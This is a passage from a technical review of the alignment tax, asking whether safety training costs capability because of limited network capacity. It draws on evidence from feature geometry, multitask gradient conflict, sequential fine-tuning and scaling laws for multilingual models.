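The missing sign is a more serious problem. Suppose training moves the model a distance B straight along the safety direction. By Young's first-order formula, capability i changes by B(γ_i + ε_i), where ε_i is the accidental overlap. If directions are random, ε_i is as likely to be positive as negative, so about half of the unrelated capabilities should improve.

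A narrow network would have larger changes in both directions, typically 3.1% of B at a width of 1,024 compared with 1.1% at 8,192. But the changes would roughly cancel at either width when averaged over many tests, so random overlap alone does not predict the drop in average accuracy that Bai and colleagues reported in small models.

The argument could work under a different assumption, but it would need a second-order theory that the paper does not develop. If pretraining had already brought the model to its best setting for some skill, moving either way along that skill's direction would do harm that grows with the square of the overlap. The total damage would then be roughly proportional to m′/d and would shrink with width. But the slope of the score is zero at that best setting, so Young's capability direction does not exist there.

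Young treats the budget B as a small limit set by the KL penalty and notes that safety and capability directions may rotate when the shift is large. The linear approximation may therefore be inaccurate for training with a penalty as weak as the one Bai and colleagues used, especially if small models moved further than large ones.

### Structured features and separate inputs

Real features are probably not packed at random, as Young acknowledges. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on lists of which words from a 10,000-word vocabulary occur in passages of Wikipedia text. The networks had to compress each list into far fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Words that often occur together received overlapping directions, and this overlap helped with reconstruction. For example, the presence of "December" helped the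 network reconstruct "Christmas".

Prieto and colleagues saw clear clusters of related words at a width of 200 and weaker ones at 800. The clusters returned at width 800 when training included weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. In a simpler experiment with 12 related features, the network arranged them in a circle with fewer than 6 dimensions, placed them in opposite pairs at moderate widths, and gave each its own direction with 12 dimensions.

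This weakens the assumption that extra overlap in a narrow network is random and harmful. Some of it may be an efficient way to use related features. Such overlap also does not fit neatly into Young's two categories. It is not intrinsic, because it disappears at full width, but it is not accidental either, because the data determine it. It is less clear how safety training would affect this arrangement. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that when features share directions, modifying one inevitably perturbs others, and the perturbation could do harm even if the original overlap was helpful.

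Geometric overlap may also matter less when two features appear on different inputs. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines a measure of interference that is zero for two features that are never active together, whatever the angle between them. A prompt will rarely contain both a request for help with a crime and a school algebra problem. Ideally, safety training would shift the vectors for the crime request but not those for the algebra problem, so the angle between refusal and algebra would hardly affect the algebra score.

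Young's theory cannot represent this solution because it replaces the separate shift on each input with the average over all inputs. Young considers the average suitable for benchmark scores, but even on benchmarks, a method that changes the model's behavior only on the relevant prompts could avoid a loss that the average shift seems to imply. τ does not measure whether small networks are worse at confining changes to the right prompts.

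The restriction to one layer is another weakness. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that directions at right angles in one layer can still influence each other in later ones. It also finds that refusal involves several directions, apparently more in larger models.

Later layers also have to compute with the features they receive, which can take more resources than representing them. Shi and colleagues review a theoretical result for families of simple logical tasks on sparse inputs. A layer of width d can represent a number of features that grows exponentially with d. But if a network of constant depth and numerical precision can be set up to compute any task in the family, it can produce at most about d²/log d outputs. The number of weights in such a network grows roughly as d², so this limit depends more on parameter count than on the number of available directions.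 The limit applies to networks flexible enough for the whole family, and a single specialised task may need far less. If alignment reduces small models' performance because they lack the capacity to compute new distinctions, measuring angles at one layer might not reveal the problem.

### Measuring the angle in trained models

Young reports no experiment. The paper shows that several earlier findings are consistent with its geometry, but Young declines to count them as evidence because any model with an adjustable degree of trade-off would also fit them.

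The paper proposes a test: measure τ_i for each task in a family of models of increasing width. If τ_i falls as width grows, the task's overlap with safety was accidental and scaling should help. If it levels off above zero, the overlap is intrinsic and the objective would have to change. Researchers could measure the angles before any safety training, so they could predict which capabilities will suffer and then check. Checking would also require measuring capability loss at a fixed level of safety for each model size, and Canale could not find such measurements in any published work.

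The angles are hard to measure precisely enough for Young's test. Researchers usually estimate a direction by subtracting the model's average vector for one set of prompts from its average vector for a contrasting set. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) shows that a small sample can mislead. With 8 pairs of safety prompts, the cosine between the safety direction and a direction for political content appeared to be between 0.14 and 0.45 in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. With 120 pairs, it never exceeded 0.06. The paper recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. Young's test needs even more precision, because the accidental cosines are typically 0.031 at a width of 1,024 and 0.011 at 8,192.

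*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) comes close to the required measurement. It estimates a safety direction by contrasting refusal with compliance, and a reasoning direction by contrasting correct solutions with the base model's own wrong ones, then reports the cosine between the two directions at every layer. The safety direction relies on one fixed refusal text, and the paper warns that it may not capture the full variety of refusals. Repeating these measurements across a range of widths would test part of Young's prediction.

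There may be no separate safety direction. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models with about 1B to 7B parameters. They identified the main directions of the weight changes that turned each base model into its aligned version. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. Both the maths training and the harmful training were more effective with these directions than with random ones.

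Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture that was one-fifth harmful and removed the same directions from the update. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. They concluded that safety is entangled with general learning. But the main directions may simply be those in which any change strongly affects behaviour.

If so, the tax rate could be high in all of these models for reasons that have little to do with accidental packing. The comparison with Young is indirect, because most of these experiments concern directions in weight space, while Young's theory concerns the vectors a layer produces. But Ponkshe and colleagues also examined such vectors in one experiment, and found that harmful and helpful prompts occupied overlapping regions.

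Geometric predictions can work in at least one related setting. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) calculates a score for how much a fine-tuning update overlaps with the weight directions to which alignment is most sensitive. Higher scores predicted greater damage to alignment. The alignment tax runs in the opposite direction, with alignment training reducing capability, but the result suggests that a similar score could predict that loss too.

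### Dividing by width

*Lying Is Just a Phase*, by Adil Amin, appears to offer direct evidence for a width effect. Amin compared scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model chooses plausible continuations, with scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether it avoids common falsehoods. In the eight Pythia models, from 70M to 12B parameters, the correlation was −0.989, so models with better HellaSwag scores had worse TruthfulQA scores. After Amin divided both scores by model width, the correlation became +0.963. The sign also changed in the other four families Amin tested this way.

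| Family | Correlation of raw scores | After division by width |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.989 | +0.963 |
| OPT | −0.428 | +0.926 |
| BLOOM | −0.981 | +0.995 |
| Cerebras | −0.983 | +0.996 |
| GPT-Neo | −0.982 | +0.985 |

Amin takes this as a sign that capabilities compete only because a narrow model's output layer has limited room for them. However, these are all base models, which had no safety training. Amin's "alignment tax" is a negative relation between two test scores across model sizes, not a loss caused by training on preferences.

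The division can also produce the result by itself. In an invented example with four models, each twice as wide as the last, reasoning scores rise steadily while truthfulness scores fall steadily, so the raw correlation is exactly −1.

| Relative width | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 40 | 42 | 20 | 21 |
| 4 | 50 | 39 | 12.5 | 9.75 |
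| 8 | 60 | 36 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

After division by width, both columns fall and their correlation is +0.99. Width grows so much faster than the scores that the divided numbers mostly reflect width. Dividing by any other quantity that grew as quickly, such as the electricity used in training, would have much the same effect. Amin concedes that a shared, growing denominator can create a spurious positive correlation.

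Amin therefore relies on a second test that involves no division. It measures the cosine between a model's average vectors for reasoning prompts and for truthfulness prompts, before and after the output layer. In Pythia-1B the cosine fell from 0.725 to 0.639 at the output, and replacing the output layer with a wider one raised it to 0.805. This is better evidence because it uses the same model and prompts throughout. But the output layer increased the cosine in Pythia-410M, which is narrower than Pythia-1B and should have had the worse bottleneck. Amin suggests that the problem appears only at the transition between competition and cooperation, so interference does not simply decrease with width.

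Amin also treats a high cosine as cooperation between capabilities, whereas Young's τ counts any overlap with safety, positive or negative, as a tax. The two measures could agree if τ kept the sign of the overlap. Even then, a high cosine between average vectors shows only that the model represents two kinds of prompt similarly, not that it can handle both well.

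## Interference between tasks that share parameters

Angles measured inside a trained network are only indirect evidence that skills harm each other. Researchers can test this more directly by training one network on several tasks at once, which is called multitask learning, and comparing its performance on each task with that of a network trained on that task alone. If tasks harm each other because the network has too few parameters, the harm should shrink as the network grows.

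### Transfer and gradient conflict

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, call it positive transfer when a network does better on a task after learning it alongside another task than after learning it alone, and negative transfer when it does worse. Training on two tasks together can produce positive transfer for one and negative transfer for the other. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained networks to analyse images of buildings. Adding the task of predicting which way surfaces face improved performance on the other task in 15 of 16 networks, but performance on the surface task tended to get worse.

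Many researchers explain negative transfer by looking at gradients. A task's gradient, g, lists how steeply its loss rises with each parameter, and training moves the parameters a small step against it. If the step on task A has size η, the loss on task B changes by approximately

$$L_B(\theta - \eta\, g_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle g_A, g_B\rangle$$

A step on A also improves B when the dot product is positive, but makes B worse when it is negative, in which case the two gradients conflict. The formula holds only for small steps because it ignores curvature. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) avoids the approximation by measuring how an update on one task changes the loss on another, then groups tasks that help each other.

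*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a method called PCGrad, which removes the conflict at each step. If g_A and g_B conflict, it replaces g_A with

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{\langle g_A, g_B\rangle}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\, g_B$$

and treats g_B in the same way. The new gradient is at right angles to the other task's original one, so a small step along it leaves that task's loss almost unchanged.

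### Two parameters or one

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, which both start at 0, and two tasks with the losses

$$L_A = \tfrac12 (x-1)^2, \qquad L_B = \tfrac12 (y-x-1)^2$$

The gradients at the start are (−1, 0) and (1, −1), with dot product −1. A step of size 0.1 on task A moves x to 0.1, which lowers L_A from 0.5 to 0.405 and raises L_B from 0.5 to 0.605. The formula gives a rise of 0.1, and the extra 0.005 comes from curvature. Despite this conflict, both losses are zero at x = 1 and y = 2, and ordinary training on their sum will reach that point.

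If we remove y by fixing it at 0, task A still needs x = 1, but task B needs x = −1, so no setting solves both. The best even compromise is x = 0, which leaves each loss at 0.5. The gradients at the start are −1 and 1, so their dot product is −1, the same as before.

The gradient conflict at the start therefore doesn't show whether a network has enough parameters. PCGrad can't make up for a missing parameter. With two parameters, it changes A's gradient to (−0.5, −0.5), so a step on A leaves L_B unchanged. With one parameter, it reduces both gradients to zero, so training stops.

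*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difference in terms of the best available solutions. Sometimes one setting of the parameters is best for every task. Otherwise, the best solutions form a Pareto front, where improving any task makes another worse. Displacement requires this trade-off at the best solutions, whereas gradients can conflict during training even when one setting is best for every task.

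### How much room several tasks need

Wu and colleagues calculate how wide a shared layer must be to avoid interference in a simple linear network. All tasks share this layer, and each has its own output weights. Each task needs only one dimension of the shared layer, so a layer of width k or more can hold the best solution to each of k tasks. Joint training then need not harm any task, but it need not help either, because nothing forces the tasks to use the same dimensions.

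A wider shared layer is not always better. Wu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of language network, on six text-classification tasks with shared widths from 5 to 500. The best width was 100, which gave an average accuracy of 85.1%. Six separate networks, each at its own best width, averaged 82.6% with a total width of 1,205, about twelve times that of the shared network. The shared network was less accurate than the separate networks on two tasks, including question classification, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 78.7%.

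Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, derives a more general limit for T tasks that share a representation Z:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(Z;Y_t) \le C + R$$

Here I(Z; Y_t) is the number of bits the representation provides about the answer to task t. C is the number of bits it can carry about the input, and R measures how much the answers to different tasks overlap. If ten unrelated tasks need one bit each and C is 8, the representation can provide at most 0.8 bits per task on average, so no training method can prevent some loss. Khan points out that methods such as PCGrad are not guaranteed to remove interference at a given capacity.

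C limits how much information a layer can carry about a single input, unlike storage capacity. Deciding whether to refuse or answer a prompt needs at most one bit. That seems a small addition for a layer with hundreds or thousands of values, although tone, honesty and the content of a good answer would need more.

### What happens when the network grows

Standley and colleagues trained every combination of five image tasks in a network with about 4M parameters, then repeated the experiment with 16.5M parameters. They used 3.9 million training images for both sizes. In the small network, training tasks in pairs made loss 7.56% worse than training each task alone in a network of the same size. Training all five tasks together made it 19% worse.

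At both sizes, each single-task network had half the computation of the shared network, so each pair of tasks had the same total budget whether or not the tasks shared a network. Sharing made performance 1.15% worse in the small network and 13.54% better in the large one.

The average overstates the support for the capacity explanation. Ten pairs give 20 results, one for each task in each pair. Sharing helped in 11 of the 20 in the small network and 12 in the large one. Five very large gains, four in edge detection, account for the whole improvement in the large network, and the other 15 results average slightly below zero. The effects of particular pairings in the small network were also almost uncorrelated with their effects in the large one (0.08). Standley and colleagues did not search for the best training settings at either size, so some of these differences may have little to do with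 capacity.

Royer, Blankevoort and Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, also used images but tested more network sizes and combinations, and tuned the single-task baselines. As networks grew, joint training generally improved relative to single-task training. For one combination, photographs and sketches, it went from worse than single-task training to better.

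However, the proportion of conflicting gradients hardly depended on network size. On DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, changing the network's width produced less than a fifth as much variance in this proportion as changing the learning rate. Conflicts often became more common late in training, while the loss was still falling. Larger networks therefore seem to benefit more from joint training without having noticeably fewer conflicts, which is similar to the effect of the second parameter in the example above.

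Even this benefit may come from regularisation rather than spare capacity. Royer and colleagues found that when joint training improved results on test images, it generally did not improve them on the training images. The second task apparently regularised the networks, meaning that it kept them from fitting their training data too closely. Larger networks may have more to gain from this.

If conflict along the way were the main cause of negative transfer, methods that remove it should help. They usually do not help much:

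- In the narrowest DomainNet network, Royer and colleagues got an average accuracy of 46.8% by simply averaging the task losses and 42.8% with PCGrad. They note that such methods were not designed for data of this kind. On a set of face-recognition tasks, the differences were tiny.
- Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found no specialised method that consistently beat adding up the losses and applying ordinary regularisation.
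- Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into French and Chinese. Five specialised methods all ended on the same trade-off curve that the researchers could trace by changing the proportion of French in the training data.

Xin and colleagues shifted the whole curve by making the model deeper. Increasing it from 120M to 187M parameters allowed lower losses on both languages. This does not prove that interference fell, because a larger model would normally have a lower loss on each language even if it learned that language alone. Measuring the change in interference requires comparing joint and single-task training at each size.

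Sometimes a larger network does not reduce interference between tasks. *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) widened a network trained on a pair of tasks with especially strong negative transfer. The harm persisted at every width tested, and the paper attributes it to differences between the tasks' data. The pair was an extreme case, but it shows that negative transfer alone is not a reliable sign that a network lacks capacity.

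### Evidence from language models

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence on size in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They pretrained OLMo models from 4M to 4B parameters on ordinary text and inserted two artificial tasks, comparing and adding numbers represented by arbitrary tokens. These tasks appeared at frequencies ranging from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks.

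The paper's explanation combines limited capacity with competition between tasks. In a simplified network of width N, the best solution keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is a task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that common tasks have features with utilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. A rare task makes up 1% of the data and has one feature of importance 10, so that feature's utility is 0.10. A network of width 3 learns the rare task, but a network of width 2 does not. The narrower network could represent the rare feature, but using a dimension for it would increase the total loss.

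This resembles displacement, but what a small network loses depends on the data mixture as well as on its size. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent in the data might be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model.

Their gradient measurements are harder to interpret. In the 20M model, gradients from ordinary text had a cosine of 0.10 ± 0.09 with the direction that would improve the comparison task. In the 1B model, the average was almost exactly zero. By the first-order formula, a positive cosine would help the task, so the small model's average alone is not evidence of harm. Its large variation between batches is better evidence that ordinary text disturbed what the model had learned. These measurements cover only selected neurons in the first layer.

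By contrast, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that gradient interference during fine-tuning was about equally severe in two Llama models, so the size of the 8B model did not remove it. The interference was strongest in the earliest layers. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) also reports that conflicts concentrate in a few layers. If tasks compete mainly in a few layers, total parameter count may be a poor measure of the capacity available to them. Neither finding establishes that the models had to give up a skill, since gradients can conflict even when one set of parameters could perform all the tasks well.

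### Filling a model with instruction-tuning tasks

Instruction tuning is a form of multitask learning, and Wei and colleagues conjectured that about 40 tasks could fill the capacity of a model as large as 8B parameters. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues later varied the number of tasks directly. They tuned each of five sizes of Google's T5 model separately on random sets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the full collection of 1,873. The sizes were Small (about 80M parameters), Base (250M), Large (780M), XL (3B) and XXL (11B).

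Every set included the same eight "held-in" tasks, four on question answering and four on whether one sentence follows from another. Longpre and colleagues measured performance on these tasks and on MMLU, a held-out test of knowledge and reasoning across 57 subjects.

MMLU scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks. Only T5-Small peaked before the full collection of tasks was included, while every larger model was still improving. Longpre and colleagues concluded that even T5-Base may not have exhausted its capacity.

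T5-Base's results are strong evidence against Wei and colleagues' conjecture. T5-Base learned about 47 times as many tasks as their 8B model with about a thirty-second of the parameters, or roughly 1,500 times as many tasks per parameter. If that did not use up T5-Base's capacity, 40 tasks are unlikely to have used up an 8B model's. Capacity could still matter below about 100M parameters, since T5-Small peaked early.

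The experiments differ in several ways that make the comparison inexact:

- **Architecture.** T5 has one component that reads the prompt and another that writes the answer, whereas Wei and colleagues used a single network that predicts the next token.
- **Training data.** The newer collection balanced its sources and included solved examples and step-by-step reasoning, which could have made the tuning less harmful at any size.
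- **Held-out tests.** Wei and colleagues excluded whole categories of task from training. The larger collection probably contains more tasks that resemble MMLU questions.
- **Baseline.** The curves compare tuned models with each other, so a rising curve does not by itself show that a tuned model beat its base model.

Tasks also differ in how much demand they add. Longpre and colleagues caution that many tasks from one source may add little, so 1,873 tasks may make far less than 47 times the demand of 40. But the difference in tasks per parameter is so large that it could shrink a hundredfold and still be evidence against the conjecture. The other differences, such as a narrower training mixture, could instead explain why tuning harmed the 8B model.

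The held-in results fit the capacity explanation better. Performance on those eight tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, and larger models peaked at a higher number of tasks and declined less. A network short of capacity would behave this way. However, adding tasks also tends to reduce each held-in task's share of training, which could lower its score even in a network with plenty of capacity.

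### Learning together and learning in sequence

Multitask learning trains the tasks together, so the network can keep adjusting until it finds a solution that suits all of them. Alignment instead comes after pretraining, usually without the old data, so nothing in the new objective directly rewards the model for keeping an old skill.

In the two-parameter example, suppose the model has already learned task B and is at x = 0, y = 1, where L_B and its gradient are both zero. The first-order formula then predicts that training on A will not harm B. But training on A alone moves x to 1 and leaves y at 1, which raises L_B to 0.5. The model had enough capacity to solve both tasks, at x = 1, y = 2, so the entire increase was avoidable.

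With only one parameter, a model that has learned B starts at x = −1. Only x = 1 solves A, and L_B is 2 there, so the model can't learn A without getting worse at B. Someone who saw only the scores before and after training would see B get worse in both cases and could not tell whether this was avoidable.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5B reasoning model on maths, science, logic and code, either all together or one after another. They tried each schedule with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

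| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Fine-tuning, together | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Fine-tuning, in sequence | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, together | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, in sequence | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Fine-tuning on all four tasks together raised all four scores, so the model evidently had room for them. Fine-tuning on the tasks in sequence lowered all four scores, and logic dropped by far the most. Since the model was the same, lack of capacity cannot explain that drop.

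Training on the tasks in sequence with reinforcement learning caused no such loss. Zhu and colleagues found that its weight updates were far smaller, with an average length of 0.03 compared with 7.4 for fine-tuning. Its updates for different tasks were also almost at right angles to each other. They attribute this partly to their algorithm, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. These relative scores add up to zero, so any gradient component common to all the answers cancels out.

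Bai and colleagues found severe alignment taxes in small models after RLHF. We would expect little damage even at that size if all reinforcement learning worked as it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different methods and tasks. Zhu and colleagues also report results for only one model size, so their experiment cannot show whether the damage from sequential training shrinks as models grow.

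In one experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples of a rare task fixed but delivered them in groups, with up to 100 batches between groups. Longer gaps made the task harder to learn, and larger models retained more from one group to the next. For an old skill, post-training without the old data is like a gap that never ends. This suggests that a small model might lose more during alignment than a large one, even if some setting of its parameters would preserve its old skills alongside the new behaviour. But the tasks in this experiment were rare and only partly learned, and a skill that a model has practised billions of times in pretraining may be much harder to dislodge.

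## The curse of multilinguality as a measured analogue

Languages are probably the best-measured case of many skills sharing one network. Researchers can choose from hundreds of them, add a few at a time, and score them all by prediction loss. As a model of fixed size learns more languages, those with little training text (low-resource languages) usually improve at first, because patterns learned from other languages transfer to them. Beyond some number of languages, overall performance drops. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality and usually attribute it to limited capacity.

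The drop is smaller in larger models, as the alignment tax often is. But the comparison is useful only if a preference objective and a new language place similar demands on a network.

### Adding languages at a fixed size

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "curse of multilinguality" and a 100-language model called XLM-R in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained models to fill in hidden words in text from 7, 15, 30, 60 or 100 languages, then tested them on XNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially for low-resource languages such as Urdu. With 100 languages, overall accuracy was 67.7%, down from 71.8% with 7.

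Conneau and colleagues then widened the model as they added languages, from 768 values per layer for 7 languages to 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one. The 100-language model still did worse, although each of its layers had about 2.25 times as many weights as a layer of the 7-language model.

They attributed the remaining gap to the vocabulary. Every model had 150,000 vocabulary entries, so the 100-language model had fewer per language. In another experiment, they enlarged a 100-language model's vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 entries and narrowed its layers to keep the total number of parameters fixed. Accuracy rose by 2.8%, so some of the curse came from how the parameters were distributed rather than from their total number.

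Undertraining can also look like a lack of capacity. Conneau and colleagues found that an earlier multilingual model had not been trained for long enough. Longer training and a new implementation raised its XNLI accuracy from 71.3% to more than 75%, a gain almost as large as the loss from increasing the number of languages from 7 to 100.

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, removed the vocabulary problem by giving each target language its own fixed vocabulary. They trained more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. They expressed the effect of adding ten other languages as an estimate of how much target-language text a model of the same size, trained only on that language, would need to reach the same score.

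For a language with only a million tokens of text, adding other languages was equivalent to having up to 33% more data in that language. For a language with a billion tokens, adding a billion tokens of other languages hurt the smallest models (about 9M parameters) as much as losing 88% of that language's data, and the largest (about 46M) as much as losing 63%. The models still saw all of their target-language text, so reduced exposure to it does not explain the harm.

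The difference between 88% and 63% probably exaggerates the effect of size. Extra training text improves a very small model only slightly, so even slightly worse predictions are equivalent to losing a large share of its training data.

### A crossing point that moves with the data

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, compared models that translate between English and one focus language with models that also learn other languages. They defined interference as

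$$I = \frac{L_{\text{bi}} - L_{\text{multi}}}{L_{\text{bi}}}$$

where L_bi is the test loss of the model trained on the focus language alone and L_multi is the loss of the multilingual model on the same language. A negative value means that the other languages did harm, and a positive value means that they helped.

The models had 11M, 44M, 176M or 704M parameters, not counting the vocabulary table. In one comparison, 15 million English–Spanish sentence pairs made up a fifth of the training data. The two smallest models had severe interference, the 176M model had none, and the 704M model translated into Spanish noticeably better than it would have without training on the other languages.

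Model size, the amount of Spanish data and its share of the total mattered, but the number of languages had little effect by itself. Shaham and colleagues fixed the amount of non-Spanish data at 15.2 million pairs and divided it among 1, 4 or 14 languages. With the full Spanish dataset, the division made almost no difference.

They also cut the Spanish data to a quarter, from 15.2 to 3.8 million pairs, and reduced the other data in proportion. The 44M model on the smaller dataset crossed from benefit to harm at the same data ratio as the 176M model on the full one. The crossover formula given earlier predicts this, because quadrupling the demand quadruples the size at which displacement stops. This is unusually direct support for a capacity limit, though it comes from only one pair of models.

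Like the alignment bonus, the gains in large models need another explanation. On the smaller Spanish dataset, adding other languages lowered the 704M model's loss by more than 10%, even when there was 32 times as much data in those languages as in Spanish. A large model may overfit when trained on few examples, and other languages could prevent this, much as a second task seemed to regularise the image networks that Royer and colleagues studied. Transfer between languages could also contribute.

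Some reported interference may have come from poor training settings. Researchers often sample low-resource languages more heavily than their share of the data, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. A common value is 5, but Shaham and colleagues found that values of 1 or 2 were often better for all languages in the two larger models. Tuning the temperature could therefore remove much of the interference in those models. In the two smaller models, at the settings tested, raising the temperature usually helped low-resource languages at the expense of the others.

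### Scaling laws for added languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated how much larger a model must be to learn more languages without getting worse at any of them. (Longpre also led the work on the Flan Collection.) Their 774 training runs covered models from 10M to 8B parameters. For K languages, N parameters and D_t tokens of text in the target language, they modelled its loss as

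$$L = L_\infty + A\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\frac{K^{\psi}}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

L_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The middle term is the loss due to limited model size, and the last term is the loss due to limited data. The fitted φ was 0.11, so adding languages increases the size term. The fitted ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own because it benefits from the others.

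When the number of languages is multiplied by r, the model must grow by a factor of r^(φ/α) to keep the size term constant. Longpre and colleagues calculate that four times as many languages require 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. These figures imply exponents of about 0.24 for parameters and 0.73 for text.

| Change in languages | More parameters | More total text |
|---|---|---|
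| 10 to 11 | 2.3% | 7% |
| 10 to 20 | 18% | 66% |
| 10 to 40 | 40% | 174% |
| 100 to 101 | 0.24% | 0.7% |

Four times as many languages require only 1.4 times as many parameters. They would require four times as many if each language needed its own separate part of the network, so the languages must share most of what the model learns. By the same law, the size term for a model trained on 50 languages equals that of a single-language model with about 1/2.6 of its parameters.

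Under the law, the multilingual penalty shrinks smoothly as models grow, without reaching zero at any size or dropping suddenly once the network has enough room. Going from 1 to 50 languages raises the size term by about 54% in small and large models alike. But the term itself is smaller in large models, so a model with ten times the parameters has a penalty about 65% lower.

Longpre and colleagues used the same base learning rate for every model size. If this rate suited some sizes better than others, differences in optimisation could explain part of the pattern.

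### Exposure, vocabulary and data quality

A model that learns more languages often trains less on each, and the effect of this can be hard to separate from that of limited capacity. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) studied a 1.49M-parameter model that rewrites informal spellings such as "tmrw" in standard form. Its score was the proportion of possible improvement it achieved, after subtracting the errors it introduced. Averaged over ten languages, the score fell from 0.316 when the model learned two languages to 0.191 when it learned twelve, a drop of about 40%.

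When Rahbar repeated the experiment with the total amount of training data held constant, the drop grew to about 52%. Rahbar concludes that data volume does not explain the decline. But with a fixed total, each language gets much less data when there are twelve, so we would expect a steeper drop if reduced exposure were the cause.

Exposure also changed in the main experiment. Training lasted at most 8,000 steps of 256 words, or about 2 million words. That allowed up to 58 passes over the English data alone, but only about 7 over the combined data for all twelve languages. The English score fell from 0.384 to 0.088. Rahbar acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of fewer parameters per language, less exposure and interference. The experiment also used only one model size, so it cannot show whether a larger model would avoid the decline.

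In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained models that read text as images, so languages did not compete for vocabulary entries. They also controlled exposure by giving each language the same amount of training however many others there were. When an 86M-parameter model was trained on 16 languages instead of 4, its scores on the original four still fell on all five benchmarks. A 307M model trained on the same 16 languages scored higher on every benchmark than the 86M model had with four.

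This is good evidence that neither vocabulary nor exposure explains the whole curse, but weaker evidence that the larger model was free of interference. Kesen and colleagues did not train a 307M model on only four languages, and such a model might have scored even higher. They also quadrupled the batch size and adjusted the learning rate for the 16-language models, so the optimisation was not identical.

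*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (Trott and Rivière, 2026) compared 24 existing models on English and Spanish words with several meanings. Multilingual models did worse than single-language ones. The multilingual models also split words into more pieces, their vectors were spread less evenly across the available directions, and in Spanish they attended less to the words that settle the meaning.

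Together, these three measures accounted for the multilingual models' disadvantage. Word splitting and attention predicted performance much better than the spread of vectors did, so the analysis gives only limited support to the idea that crowded directions cause the harm. The analysis is correlational, though, and stronger attention to the relevant words was unexpectedly associated with worse performance.

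The curse hardly appears in some larger models. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 3B models on 40 billion tokens of English and 60 billion tokens of other languages, and varied the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When each language kept its natural share of the non-English data, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages. When low-resource languages got more weight, the loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707 over the same range. The researchers suggest that this weighting added too much low-quality text.

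Foroutan and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the ATLAS law, which would predict a larger size term for 400 languages than for 25. But Longpre and colleagues fitted that law with all languages sampled equally, whereas under the natural distribution the languages added last contribute very little text. The result therefore agrees better with Shaham and colleagues' finding that the amount of competing data matters more than the number of languages.

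### More storage at the same width

Enlarging an ordinary model increases its storage, width and computation together. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing storage alone. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer has several versions, called experts, and in this study each token passed through only one expert per layer. Adding experts increases the stored parameters but leaves the layer's width and the computation per token almost unchanged.

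Dag and colleagues measured how much the loss on 12 languages rose when a model learned 200 languages instead of those 12. They compared models trained on the same amount of text per language and averaged the results over four model sizes, from 93M to 590M parameters used per token.

| Experts | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

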